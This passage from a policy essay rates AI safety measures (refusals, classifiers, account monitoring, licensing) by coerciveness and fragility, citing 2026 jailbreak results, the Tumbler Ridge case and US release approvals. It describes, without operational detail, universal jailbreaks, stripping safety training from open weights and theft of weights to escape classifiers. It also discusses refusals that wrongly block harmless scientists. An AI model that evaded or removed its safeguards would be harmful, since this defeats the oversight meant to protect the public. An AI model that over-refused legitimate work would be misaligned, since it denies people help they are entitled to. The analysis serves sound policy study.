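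But what counts as ordinary can change. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped expand the FBI's surveillance, and they worry that AI controls could permanently enlarge government power. If raters compared each new measure with the last one, every step in a long series of small increases in coercion could score low. Raters should therefore always use the same benchmark from outside AI, such as today's restaurant hygiene rules.

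### Comparing measures without weights

Once two measures have both ratings, you may be able to choose between them without deciding how much fragility matters compared with coerciveness. One measure dominates another, in the economist's sense rather than Pettit's, if it is no worse on either rating and better on at least one. In the burglary example, a good lock dominates the sign on the gate, because it needs no more central power and holds up better. It also dominates the guards who may search anyone, because it holds up well and needs much less power. Neither the sign nor the guards dominate the other, because the sign is less coercive but more fragile.

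The comparison is fair only between measures that would prevent about the same amount of harm when they work. Otherwise, a sturdy, harmless measure that achieves almost nothing would dominate nearly every other measure.

Readers can practice with real grades from Rost, who rates six governance arrangements on six dimensions as strong, adequate, strained or failing. Two of the dimensions are close to the ratings used here. Non-domination measures whether the people affected can challenge and override decisions, and institutional resilience measures whether an arrangement withstands stress without a single point of failure.

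| Arrangement | Non-domination | Institutional resilience |
|---|---|---|
| American regulation of AI medical devices | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Adequate |
| Algorithmic sentencing in American courts | Strained | Adequate |
| International nuclear inspections | Strained | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Strained |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing |

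On these two dimensions, all the other arrangements dominate the voluntary commitments, and the first four also dominate the UK institute. Medical device regulation gives people more control than the EU AI Act but is less resilient, so neither dominates the other. The arrangements serve very different purposes, so the table illustrates the method and doesn't show which one a government should adopt.

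Small changes in the ratings can change the result. If medical device regulation moved up one grade for resilience, it would dominate everything else in the table. Rost made all the judgements alone and says another analyst could reasonably disagree, especially about the line between adequate and strained. It is sensible to have several people rate the same measures, and to trust a finding of dominance only if it still holds when a rating changes by one grade.

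### When a measure is worth its danger

When neither measure dominates, someone has to decide how much more risk of abuse to accept in exchange for more reliable protection. A government faces the same decision when it compares a single coercive measure with doing nothing. A simple calculation helps, although all the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a measure would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years by 5 percentage points if it held, and by nothing if it broke. It has a 50% chance of holding, so its expected benefit is 2.5 points. The powers it grants also add 2 points to the chance of an equally bad catastrophe through abuse, such as permanent dictatorship, so the net gain is only half a point. If its chance of holding were 30%, the expected benefit would drop to 1.5 points and the measure would do net harm.

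In general,

net gain = h × b − a

where h is the chance that the measure holds, b is the reduction in risk if it does, and a is the risk of abuse that it adds. The measure breaks even when h = a ÷ b, which here is 40%. If people think that abuse would be one and a half times as bad as the catastrophe that the measure prevents, they should multiply a by 1.5, and the break-even point rises to 60%.

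A small difference in failure rate can separate a useful measure from a harmful one. If the failure rate is constant, a measure with a 50% chance of lasting ten years has a yearly failure rate of about 7%, and one with a 30% chance has a rate of about 12%. Few analysts could confidently tell those two rates apart for a new kind of law.

Estimating the risk of abuse is at least as hard. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, asked about catastrophic harm from power centralization between 2025 and 2030. But its category also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a rater needs only the risk that one measure adds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that concentrated power alone doesn't establish that there will be a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one should explain how the power would become harmful and why the available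 ways to correct it would fail.

A rater can follow this advice by writing out the steps. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a government hostile to elections takes office, a 25% chance that it then turns the measure against its opponents, and a 40% chance that doing so keeps it in power permanently when it would otherwise have lost. Multiplying the three gives 2%, the figure in the example. Strong courts might halve the last probability, which would lower the result to 1%. Writing out the steps doesn't make the estimate accurate, but critics can then say which step they reject.

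A positive result isn't enough to justify a measure if a milder one does better. An alternative that cut the risk by only 2 points, but had an 80% chance of holding and added 0.1 points of abuse risk, would have a net gain of 1.5 points, three times that of the coercive measure. The calculation also leaves out part of Pettit's complaint. He objects to living under someone's unchecked power even if they are very unlikely to use it, so anyone who agrees with him should count living under such power as a further harm.

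### Powers that outlast the protection

The simple formula counts the full 2 points of abuse risk whether the measure works or fails. This is realistic if officials keep their powers after the measure fails. For example, foreign developers might learn to build dangerous models without the chips that an agency controls, while domestic universities and newspapers still depend on those chips.

Suppose the same measure reduces the risk of catastrophe by half a point in each year it works, and the powers it gives officials add 0.2 points of abuse risk in each year they exist. If both last ten years, the totals are again 5 points and 2 points. Now suppose the protection breaks after three years, when it has provided 1.5 points of benefit. If officials give up their powers at once, the abuse risk totals 0.6 points and the measure has a net benefit of 0.9 points. If they keep them for the full ten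 years, the measure does half a point of net harm. In this example, a rule that ended the powers along with the protection would prevent 1.4 points of abuse risk.

Lührmann (2020) cites research with Bryan Rooney showing that leaders frequently keep emergency provisions in place after the situation improves. But the V-Dem Institute's *Pandemic Backsliding*, which followed 144 countries during the pandemic, found that violations of democratic standards tended to come early and declined over time. Emergency powers sometimes recede, but it would be unwise to assume they will when nobody has set a date or condition for ending them. A law could require officials to show at regular intervals that the measure still protects people, and end their powers automatically if they can't.

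## Model refusals

Refusals are the only one of the five measures that most people have encountered. A single refusal can depend on up to four safeguards, which developers add at different stages. Most of these safeguards are easy to remove or bypass once a developer publishes the model's weights.

### How a model comes to refuse

A developer can start by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of their training data. A program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, and a small AI model then judged the documents that contained several of them. The keyword search alone cleared more than 90% of the documents, so filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

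In safety training, which comes later, the developer gives the model many dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them. This changes how the model uses its knowledge more than the knowledge itself. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, which found that such late training typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that the model keeps.

Developers can also add classifiers to a model, separate programs that label text as allowed or forbidden. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the system built by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. Anthropic trains both on artificial examples based on a written list of allowed and forbidden content, and can revise the list when new threats appear.

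That design could miss harmful answers, because an answer can look harmless when judged without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built a classifier that judges the two together. To save money, a much cheaper check first examines the guarded model's internal activity, and only the traffic it flags as suspicious, about 5.5%, goes on to the full classifier.

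Finally, a company can monitor accounts. Software flags a worrying user, employees read the conversations, and the company may ban the user or, in rare cases, call the police.

| Safeguard | What it affects | What happens when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | What the model knows | It stays in every copy, but users can supply the missing information or retrain the model |
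| Safety training | What the model is willing to do | Users can cheaply remove it |
| Classifiers | What reaches the model and the user | Users can run the model without them |
| Account monitoring | Who may keep using the service | It ends, because the developer can't see private use |

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, also notes that when testers find a weakness in a model on a company's own servers, the company can repair it for everyone at once, but can't repair copies that other people have downloaded.

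### How well refusals hold on a company's servers

The Institute's experts have found a universal jailbreak, one method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests, for every system they have tested. But finding one has become much harder on some systems. The experts sought help with biological misuse from two leading models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. They jailbroke the earlier model in ten minutes with a publicly known method, while the later one took more than seven hours and a new method.

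Anthropic's 2026 classifiers did well in the company's own tests. Cunningham and colleagues asked testers to find a single method of getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it answered more than five questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts and 1,700 hours, and nobody got all eight answers. The previous system had 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts.

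The rate of discovery fell by almost three quarters, though the new rate is based on a single success. At the old rate, testers would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using substantial effort and automated tools.

Jailbreaks can also make a model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4, its score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. They warn that attackers could probably find jailbreaks that reduce performance less.

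Other companies protect their models much less. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which reported the results of running several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. It estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every field tested, and $24 was enough for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, less than $300 was enough. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

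These prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, so a good result means only that a model resisted the attacks FAR.AI tried.

More capable models are not necessarily safer. The AI Security Institute found that differences in general ability explained only about a tenth of the differences in how well models resisted attack. The amount of work the company had put into its safeguards mattered most.

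The newest models' safeguards still fail sometimes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have more than a 50% chance of breaking the biological safeguards at least once within 24 attempts on Astra and 11 on Neon. However, the company may ban the account first, and one forbidden answer is much less useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak.

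Whether someone can break a model's refusals depends heavily on skill. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% of which succeeded. About three quarters of the contestants never broke a model, while the 1,179 who did averaged 133 successes. Safeguards that stop most amateurs can therefore fail if a few experts share their methods.

These results are hard to combine into one figure because each tester counts something different as a failure. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

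### Refusing the wrong people

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on all these tests. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) therefore introduced an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. The index tests open-weight models without classifiers, since a motivated attacker would switch them off.

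Anthropic has reduced the share of requests its classifiers block. In a month-long background trial on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 2026 system flagged 0.05%. The 2025 paper reported 0.38% for the older system, but the version of it that Cunningham and colleagues used for comparison refused only 0.073%.

Even a refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests. If one request in that million comes from someone who intends to build a weapon, and the classifier catches it, the other 499 refusals go to people with no such intention. Many of them may be scientists, because the lightweight check flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers it was compared with. Those who have a colleague to help them lose little, but a lone researcher working on a vaccine could lose a great deal.

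### What survives in public weights

Before O'Brien and colleagues' work, researchers had tried to make safety training harder to remove, but users could undo these protections within several hundred steps of retraining or fewer. Each step adjusts the model's weights once.

The protection from filtering the training data lasted much longer. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on the full set. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats. Their resistance was more than ten times better than that of earlier safeguards, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

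Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion the models were originally trained on, so a well-funded attacker might retrain them on far more. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information.

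Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. Most users don't need details of how to make a virus more infectious. But filtering out knowledge of cyberattacks would make a model much less useful, because a model that has never learned about software flaws can't help anyone repair them.

The AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A closed model's refusals may therefore keep a new cyber ability from determined attackers for only about half a year, after which they can download an open-weight model with similar abilities and remove its refusals.

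### How fragile refusals are

Refusals score high on the fragility checklist because that gap is far shorter than the two-year threshold. Better classifiers can't change this, because the attacker no longer needs the company's model.

Coverage is poor even among models that companies keep on their own servers. FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so security depends greatly on the weakest leading models the attacker can reach. Stealing a model's weights can also defeat every layer of protection, because the thief immediately escapes the classifiers and account monitoring and can then remove the safety training.

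A fragile measure can still be worth having if its purpose is to gain time. The AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it in practice. A refusal that holds for six months could prevent most of the damage if hospitals can repair their software in that time, but it achieves much less if they need three years.

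### Who decides what millions may ask

Voluntary refusals score low for coerciveness because they compel nobody, although a few companies decide what millions of people may ask. Those decisions are easiest to defend when they concern weapons of mass destruction. Artificial Analysis limited its index to harms that almost everyone condemns, and left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgement. Companies can't leave those subjects out, since their models have to respond somehow when a user asks about abortion or a disputed election, so they have the most discretion on the subjects that outside testers cover least.

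Classifiers also create latent power. Sharma and colleagues present the written list as an advantage because it lets developers change what they forbid. A company could use that flexibility to add labor strikes or a banned religion to the list and retrain its classifiers. The rating stays low because a hostile government would still need a new law or the cooperation of several companies, and users could switch to an open-weight model.

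### The Canadian case

Account monitoring raises the rating, as a case in British Columbia illustrates. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user, reportedly over conversations about gun violence. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. The company banned the account but didn't contact the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed two relatives at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at a school in Tumbler Ridge.

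Sixteen days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" the company required for a police referral. OpenAI had since made the criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a method and a time. O'Leary said the company would refer the same account under the new criteria. The ban had also failed as a safeguard, because the attacker had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered after the attacker's name became public.

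British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026 over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. The province alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that company leaders overruled them. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, the province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. A company that monitors its users also holds much of the evidence about whether it did so responsibly, and the province's attorney general complained that OpenAI had refused to hand over the attacker's chat history, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*.

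If companies reported far more people, many of the reports would be wrong. O'Leary puts the number of users in the hundreds of millions, and at that scale even a very accurate system makes many mistakes. Suppose that 100 out of 300 million users are planning an attack, and that the company reports 90 of them along with one in every 100,000 of the other users. The police would receive 90 correct reports and about 3,000 wrong ones. OpenAI has raised this worry itself. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, quotes the company's concern that unannounced police visits could cause young people "distress".

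Governments may soon make part of this decision for the companies. The premier of British Columbia called for a national reporting threshold. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) describes a federal bill, C-34, that would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and set up protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence.

Even voluntary monitoring goes well beyond ordinary regulation on one question in the coerciveness checklist, because software at an AI company scans the private conversations of a large part of the population. Restaurant inspectors, by comparison, don't listen to diners' conversations. This difference raises the rating from low to medium. A legal duty to report anyone who seemed dangerous could raise it to high, because it would also burden many innocent people and give officials wide discretion over what counts as dangerous.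 A narrow duty, with published criteria and a court to hear complaints, could stay at medium.

### Making refusals bind everyone

A government could fix some of the fragility with little coercion. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found has a defence that other developers already use, and it has published a minimum standard based on those defences. If a government bought AI only from companies that met the standard, companies with the weakest defences would have a reason to improve. Those that ignored it would lose public contracts but could still sell to everyone else.

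Purchasing rules wouldn't affect someone who downloads a model and runs it at home. To prevent that, a government would have to forbid developers to publish weights unless the model has safeguards that users can't remove. Since no known safeguard for a highly capable model is that secure, the rule would amount to a ban on publishing such models. It would restrict people before they had done any harm, and much of the burden would fall on honest researchers and small firms. For these two reasons, the rule gets a medium rating for coerciveness.

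The ban would still be fragile because Chinese companies developed both of the open-weight models in the AI Security Institute's comparison, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. A government can order a company to withdraw a model from its own servers, but to keep downloaded models out of use it would have to block foreign websites, make data centres check what their customers run, and eventually inspect private computers. This would require intrusive monitoring and give a hostile future government the means to shut down its opponents' systems, so the ban would rate high on coerciveness. Whoever controlled the list of required refusals would also decide what anyone in the country could ask a legal model.

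## Licensing and government approval of releases

A government that doesn't trust companies to police their own models can require a licence, so that officials examine a model before the public gets it. Drug regulation already works this way. A company must persuade regulators that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it.

### How a licence works

Lawmakers first have to choose a trigger, the fact about a model that brings it under the rule. Training compute is a popular choice because a developer knows the figure in advance. But Tech Policy Press argues that compute should only identify models for closer study, because developers can change what a model does with further training that uses too little compute to reach the threshold. A test of the model's abilities measures the danger more directly, but nobody can run it until the model exists.

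The law must also specify what the developer has to show and which side loses if the evidence is unclear. Suppose experts can't tell whether a model would help a novice make a dangerous virus. The model stays unreleased if the developer has to prove it is safe, but goes on sale if the agency has to prove it is dangerous.

A similar choice is who decides on a release and what happens if they do nothing. A permit rule makes the developer wait until an official approves the model, so an overworked agency causes delays. Under a veto rule, the developer can release the model unless an official objects, so an overworked agency lets dangerous models through.

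Sanctions and appeals are both less useful when they come late. A fine does little once a developer has published a model's weights, and a company whose model will be obsolete in six months gains little from winning an appeal after a year.

### Lighter duties

California and the European Union require developers to publish safety policies, test their models or report serious incidents, but developers don't need permission to release a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. China's rules for public chatbots, in force since 2023, come closer to licensing.

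| | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Very large training runs, with the heaviest duties for companies earning over $500 million a year | General-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", usually judged by training compute | Public AI services that could influence public opinion |
| What the developer must do | Publish a safety framework, report on each new model, report critical incidents | Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents | Pass a security assessment and register with the regulator |
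| Who decides on release | The developer | The developer | In practice, the regulator |
| Sanction | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also demand withdrawal | Regulators can suspend the service |
| Appeal | The state has to sue, so a court decides | EU courts | Courts under Communist Party control |

Disclosure gives officials and journalists evidence but no power to stop a release. Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, so they are much less useful for a single catastrophe than for a danger that grows slowly. Mandatory testing can find a danger earlier, but someone still needs the authority to act on the result.

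Governments can also use approval powers to control political content. China's rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so the officials who check whether a service is safe also check its politics.

### Washington's approvals in 2026

The United States has no licensing statute for AI models, but in June 2026 its government forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to limit a launch.

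The government was already in conflict with the first company, Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the president, traces the dispute to February. Anthropic had been trying to negotiate terms for supplying AI for classified work. The Department of Defense moved to designate it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers considered a danger to government systems, and OpenAI signed its own classified contract the next day. The administration then fought in federal court to keep the designation.

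In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and officials began drafting an executive order in response. According to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days. On 2 June, Trump signed a version with 30 days.

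The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government early access to those models and work with it to choose the first "trusted partners". Section 3(c) bars interpreting any of these provisions as authority for mandatory licensing.

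Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Lutnick used a 2018 export control law to require an individual licence before Anthropic shared Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the publicly available version, with any foreign national. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, and Fortune (2026) reported that it applied to Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, probably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

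Anthropic said the government was worried about a jailbreak that bypassed Fable 5's limits on some cybersecurity tasks. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. On 30 June Lutnick wrote again to say a licence was "no longer required" (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and the models returned on 1 July.

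OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

Later that month, CNBC reported that the government was also choosing which organisations could use new models early, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the CNBC story.

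The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, pointed out that by October outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

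### Was it a licence?

Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, calls the result "de facto" licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much friendlier to the technology industry, reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Their agreement makes the charge harder to dismiss as partisan.

Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped any attempt. But Lutnick stopped a release inside the country without relying on the executive order, by using a separate law written for exports.

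Whether OpenAI was coerced depends more on its motive. Under Nozick's account of coercion, the company was coerced only if it held back partly for fear of the treatment Anthropic had received. Conner thinks OpenAI must have noticed that treatment, which is plausible, but a company might also agree to a twelve-day delay to keep a good relationship with a large customer.

The episode had the parts of a licensing scheme, but most of them were hidden from the public. A classified score triggered the process, and outsiders did not know what a developer had to show. The NSA director had the formal power to classify models, but the commerce secretary imposed the sanction. A company that felt wronged could not rely on the executive order in court, because under section 5(c) the order creates no enforceable rights. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this the worst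 kind of licensing, since the government acted after the launch and without agreed thresholds. Transformer also reported that the jailbreak warning had apparently come from Amazon.

Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But a government can have a good reason for stopping a model without giving anyone else a way to check that reason.

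### Amodei's proposal

Days after losing access to its own models, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Amodei developed the idea on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks companies must slow down, but he doesn't trust them to do so voluntarily, since one company that defects can endanger everyone. He rejects a pause in AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

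Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes what he would put into law.

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even internal training, under a defined procedure meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".
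- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one.
- The law would also moderate how fast AI abilities advance across the whole industry.

This is closer to a veto than a permit, because a model that passed its tests could be released unless officials objected. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as insisting that compliance shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause.

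Some critics think the plan is too weak. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested a 60-day wait in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and found that it delayed superintelligence by about four months. The effect was small because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. In his earlier essay, Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that many years are necessary, far longer than America's lead over China, and so wants an immediate pause and an international deal.

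### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that the plan is "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to shut out competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that a large lab can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if it sells a single family of models, but the many businesses that build small custom models can't.

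The arithmetic supports him if the law covers those businesses. Suppose each review costs $2 million. A lab with $10 billion in revenue that submits four models a year would spend $8 million, or 0.08% of its revenue. A firm with $20 million in revenue that adapts 30 models for its customers would have to spend $60 million, three times its revenue.

Amodei proposes rules for frontier models, which would implicitly exempt a hospital's custom billing assistant. California similarly reserves its heaviest duties for companies with very high revenue. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that users can download and alter. An exemption wide enough to protect small firms may therefore also cover some dangerous models.

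Accusations about motive are harder to settle. The plan would restrict Anthropic's own training, and the company has already adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. But a company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. Legislators can largely avoid the question of motive by asking how much the plan would cost each kind of developer.

Secret and informal approval has the same problem. When Trump signed the June order, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed its voluntary approach but warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that the review could become a gatekeeping system that favours incumbents. A start-up without contacts in the White House would find it hard even to learn the rules.

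### How easily a licence breaks

A national licence binds only developers that a government can reach. The Trump administration left open models out of its AI framework. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said the framework was never going to be "the right tool" for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. According to The Record, the chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, and warned that removing the models later would take years. They proposed keeping the models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives. Even if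 Congress did both, businesses outside those areas could keep using the Chinese models.

This leakage limits how long a licence can protect against misuse. Like a refusal, a block on a dangerous American model might keep its hacking abilities from determined attackers for only about half a year, until open-weight models matched them. The block might also increase the leakage, because customers who suddenly lose a model have a good reason to switch to one that nobody can turn off. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) similarly warns that the June restrictions could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

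Leakage weakens a licence less when the licence aims to prevent loss of control. If an agency stops a reckless training run in California, it removes the danger from that run even if a laboratory in Beijing carries on. The remaining danger comes from the foreign laboratory, which an American licence cannot control.

Regulators may also misjudge the models they do cover. The June order's benchmark measures hacking, so it could miss a model that is poor at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses. The jailbreak complaint raises another difficulty, because the AI Security Institute has jailbroken every system it tested, and an agency that withdrew any model with a jailbreak would have to withdraw them all. The agency needs to judge how much effort a jailbreak takes and how much harm it allows, and few people can do that well. Some of them work at the Commerce Department's Center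 for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily submitted models to the center since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute.

Governments often exempt their own armed forces from regulation. The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A licensing law with that exemption could keep a model from the public while letting an army connect it to weapons, and a malfunction might then kill people. The exemption would also leave copies of the weights on more computers, giving thieves more places to steal them from.

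The last weakness is that these measures are easy to repeal. The June order is as easy to cancel as Biden's was, and Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic with just a letter. Congress may struggle to replace such measures with a statute. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto any regulation they passed. Supporters would then need two-thirds of each house to override the veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful that some Republicans will cooperate.

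Licensing rates high for fragility as a protection against misuse, because foreign open-weight models can undo it well within two years. A statute that only restrained reckless training at American companies could rate medium. The same rule in an executive order would rate high because of the risk of repeal.

### How much power it gives officials

Washington's 2026 practice also rates high for coerciveness. The government imposed the withdrawal without a new law, applied criteria that outsiders could not see, and cut off a great many customers who had done nothing wrong. On these three items of the coerciveness checklist, it went well beyond ordinary regulation.

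A later government could do more with the same tools. Conner imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Officials could also secretly require changes to what a model tells its users before allowing its release. These abuses are hypothetical, but none would require new legislation, and secrecy would make them hard to discover.

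The June order leaves room for such abuse. Its 30-day limit applies only to how long the government can have a model before other trusted partners get it. The order does not limit how long those partners can then have the model to themselves, so a friendly company could have a long advantage over its rivals.

The order may matter most for what it allows later. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, observes that Trump ruled out mandatory licensing while building the "scaffolding" for it, a government benchmark of when a model becomes dangerous. The Center considers this a sturdy foundation for oversight. The James Madison Institute sees a danger in any regulatory chokepoint, which it expects later administrations to use for political ends. Both can be right, since officials could use the same benchmark honestly, to choose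 which models to examine, or dishonestly, to identify companies they can threaten.

A licensing statute with public criteria and a right of appeal would rate medium for coerciveness. It would still hold back products before they had hurt anyone, and officials would need some discretion, but companies could learn the rules in advance and challenge decisions. California's disclosure duties rate low because the state can't stop a release and has to go to court even to collect a fine.

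### Safeguards that cost little protection

American courts faced a similar problem when states licensed films. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a censorship board block a film without a prompt hearing before a judge. The Court required a censor to approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and to prove that the film was unlawful. Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as protected speech, but Congress could adopt the same procedure either way. An agency could block a model for, say, 21 days and would then have to persuade a judge to extend the block. That would greatly reduce the agency's power to punish a critic, and the public would lose little protection if the agency was well prepared.

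If an agency published every test question, developers could train their models to pass, and the tests would stop detecting danger. The agency could instead publish the threshold, the types of ability it tests and each result, and show the questions only to a judge with security clearance. A rejected company could then check whether its rivals had faced the same standard.

The government could address much of Sacks's objection by paying for the tests. Small developers then wouldn't need an exemption because of the cost, and the law could cover a small but dangerous model without bankrupting its developer.

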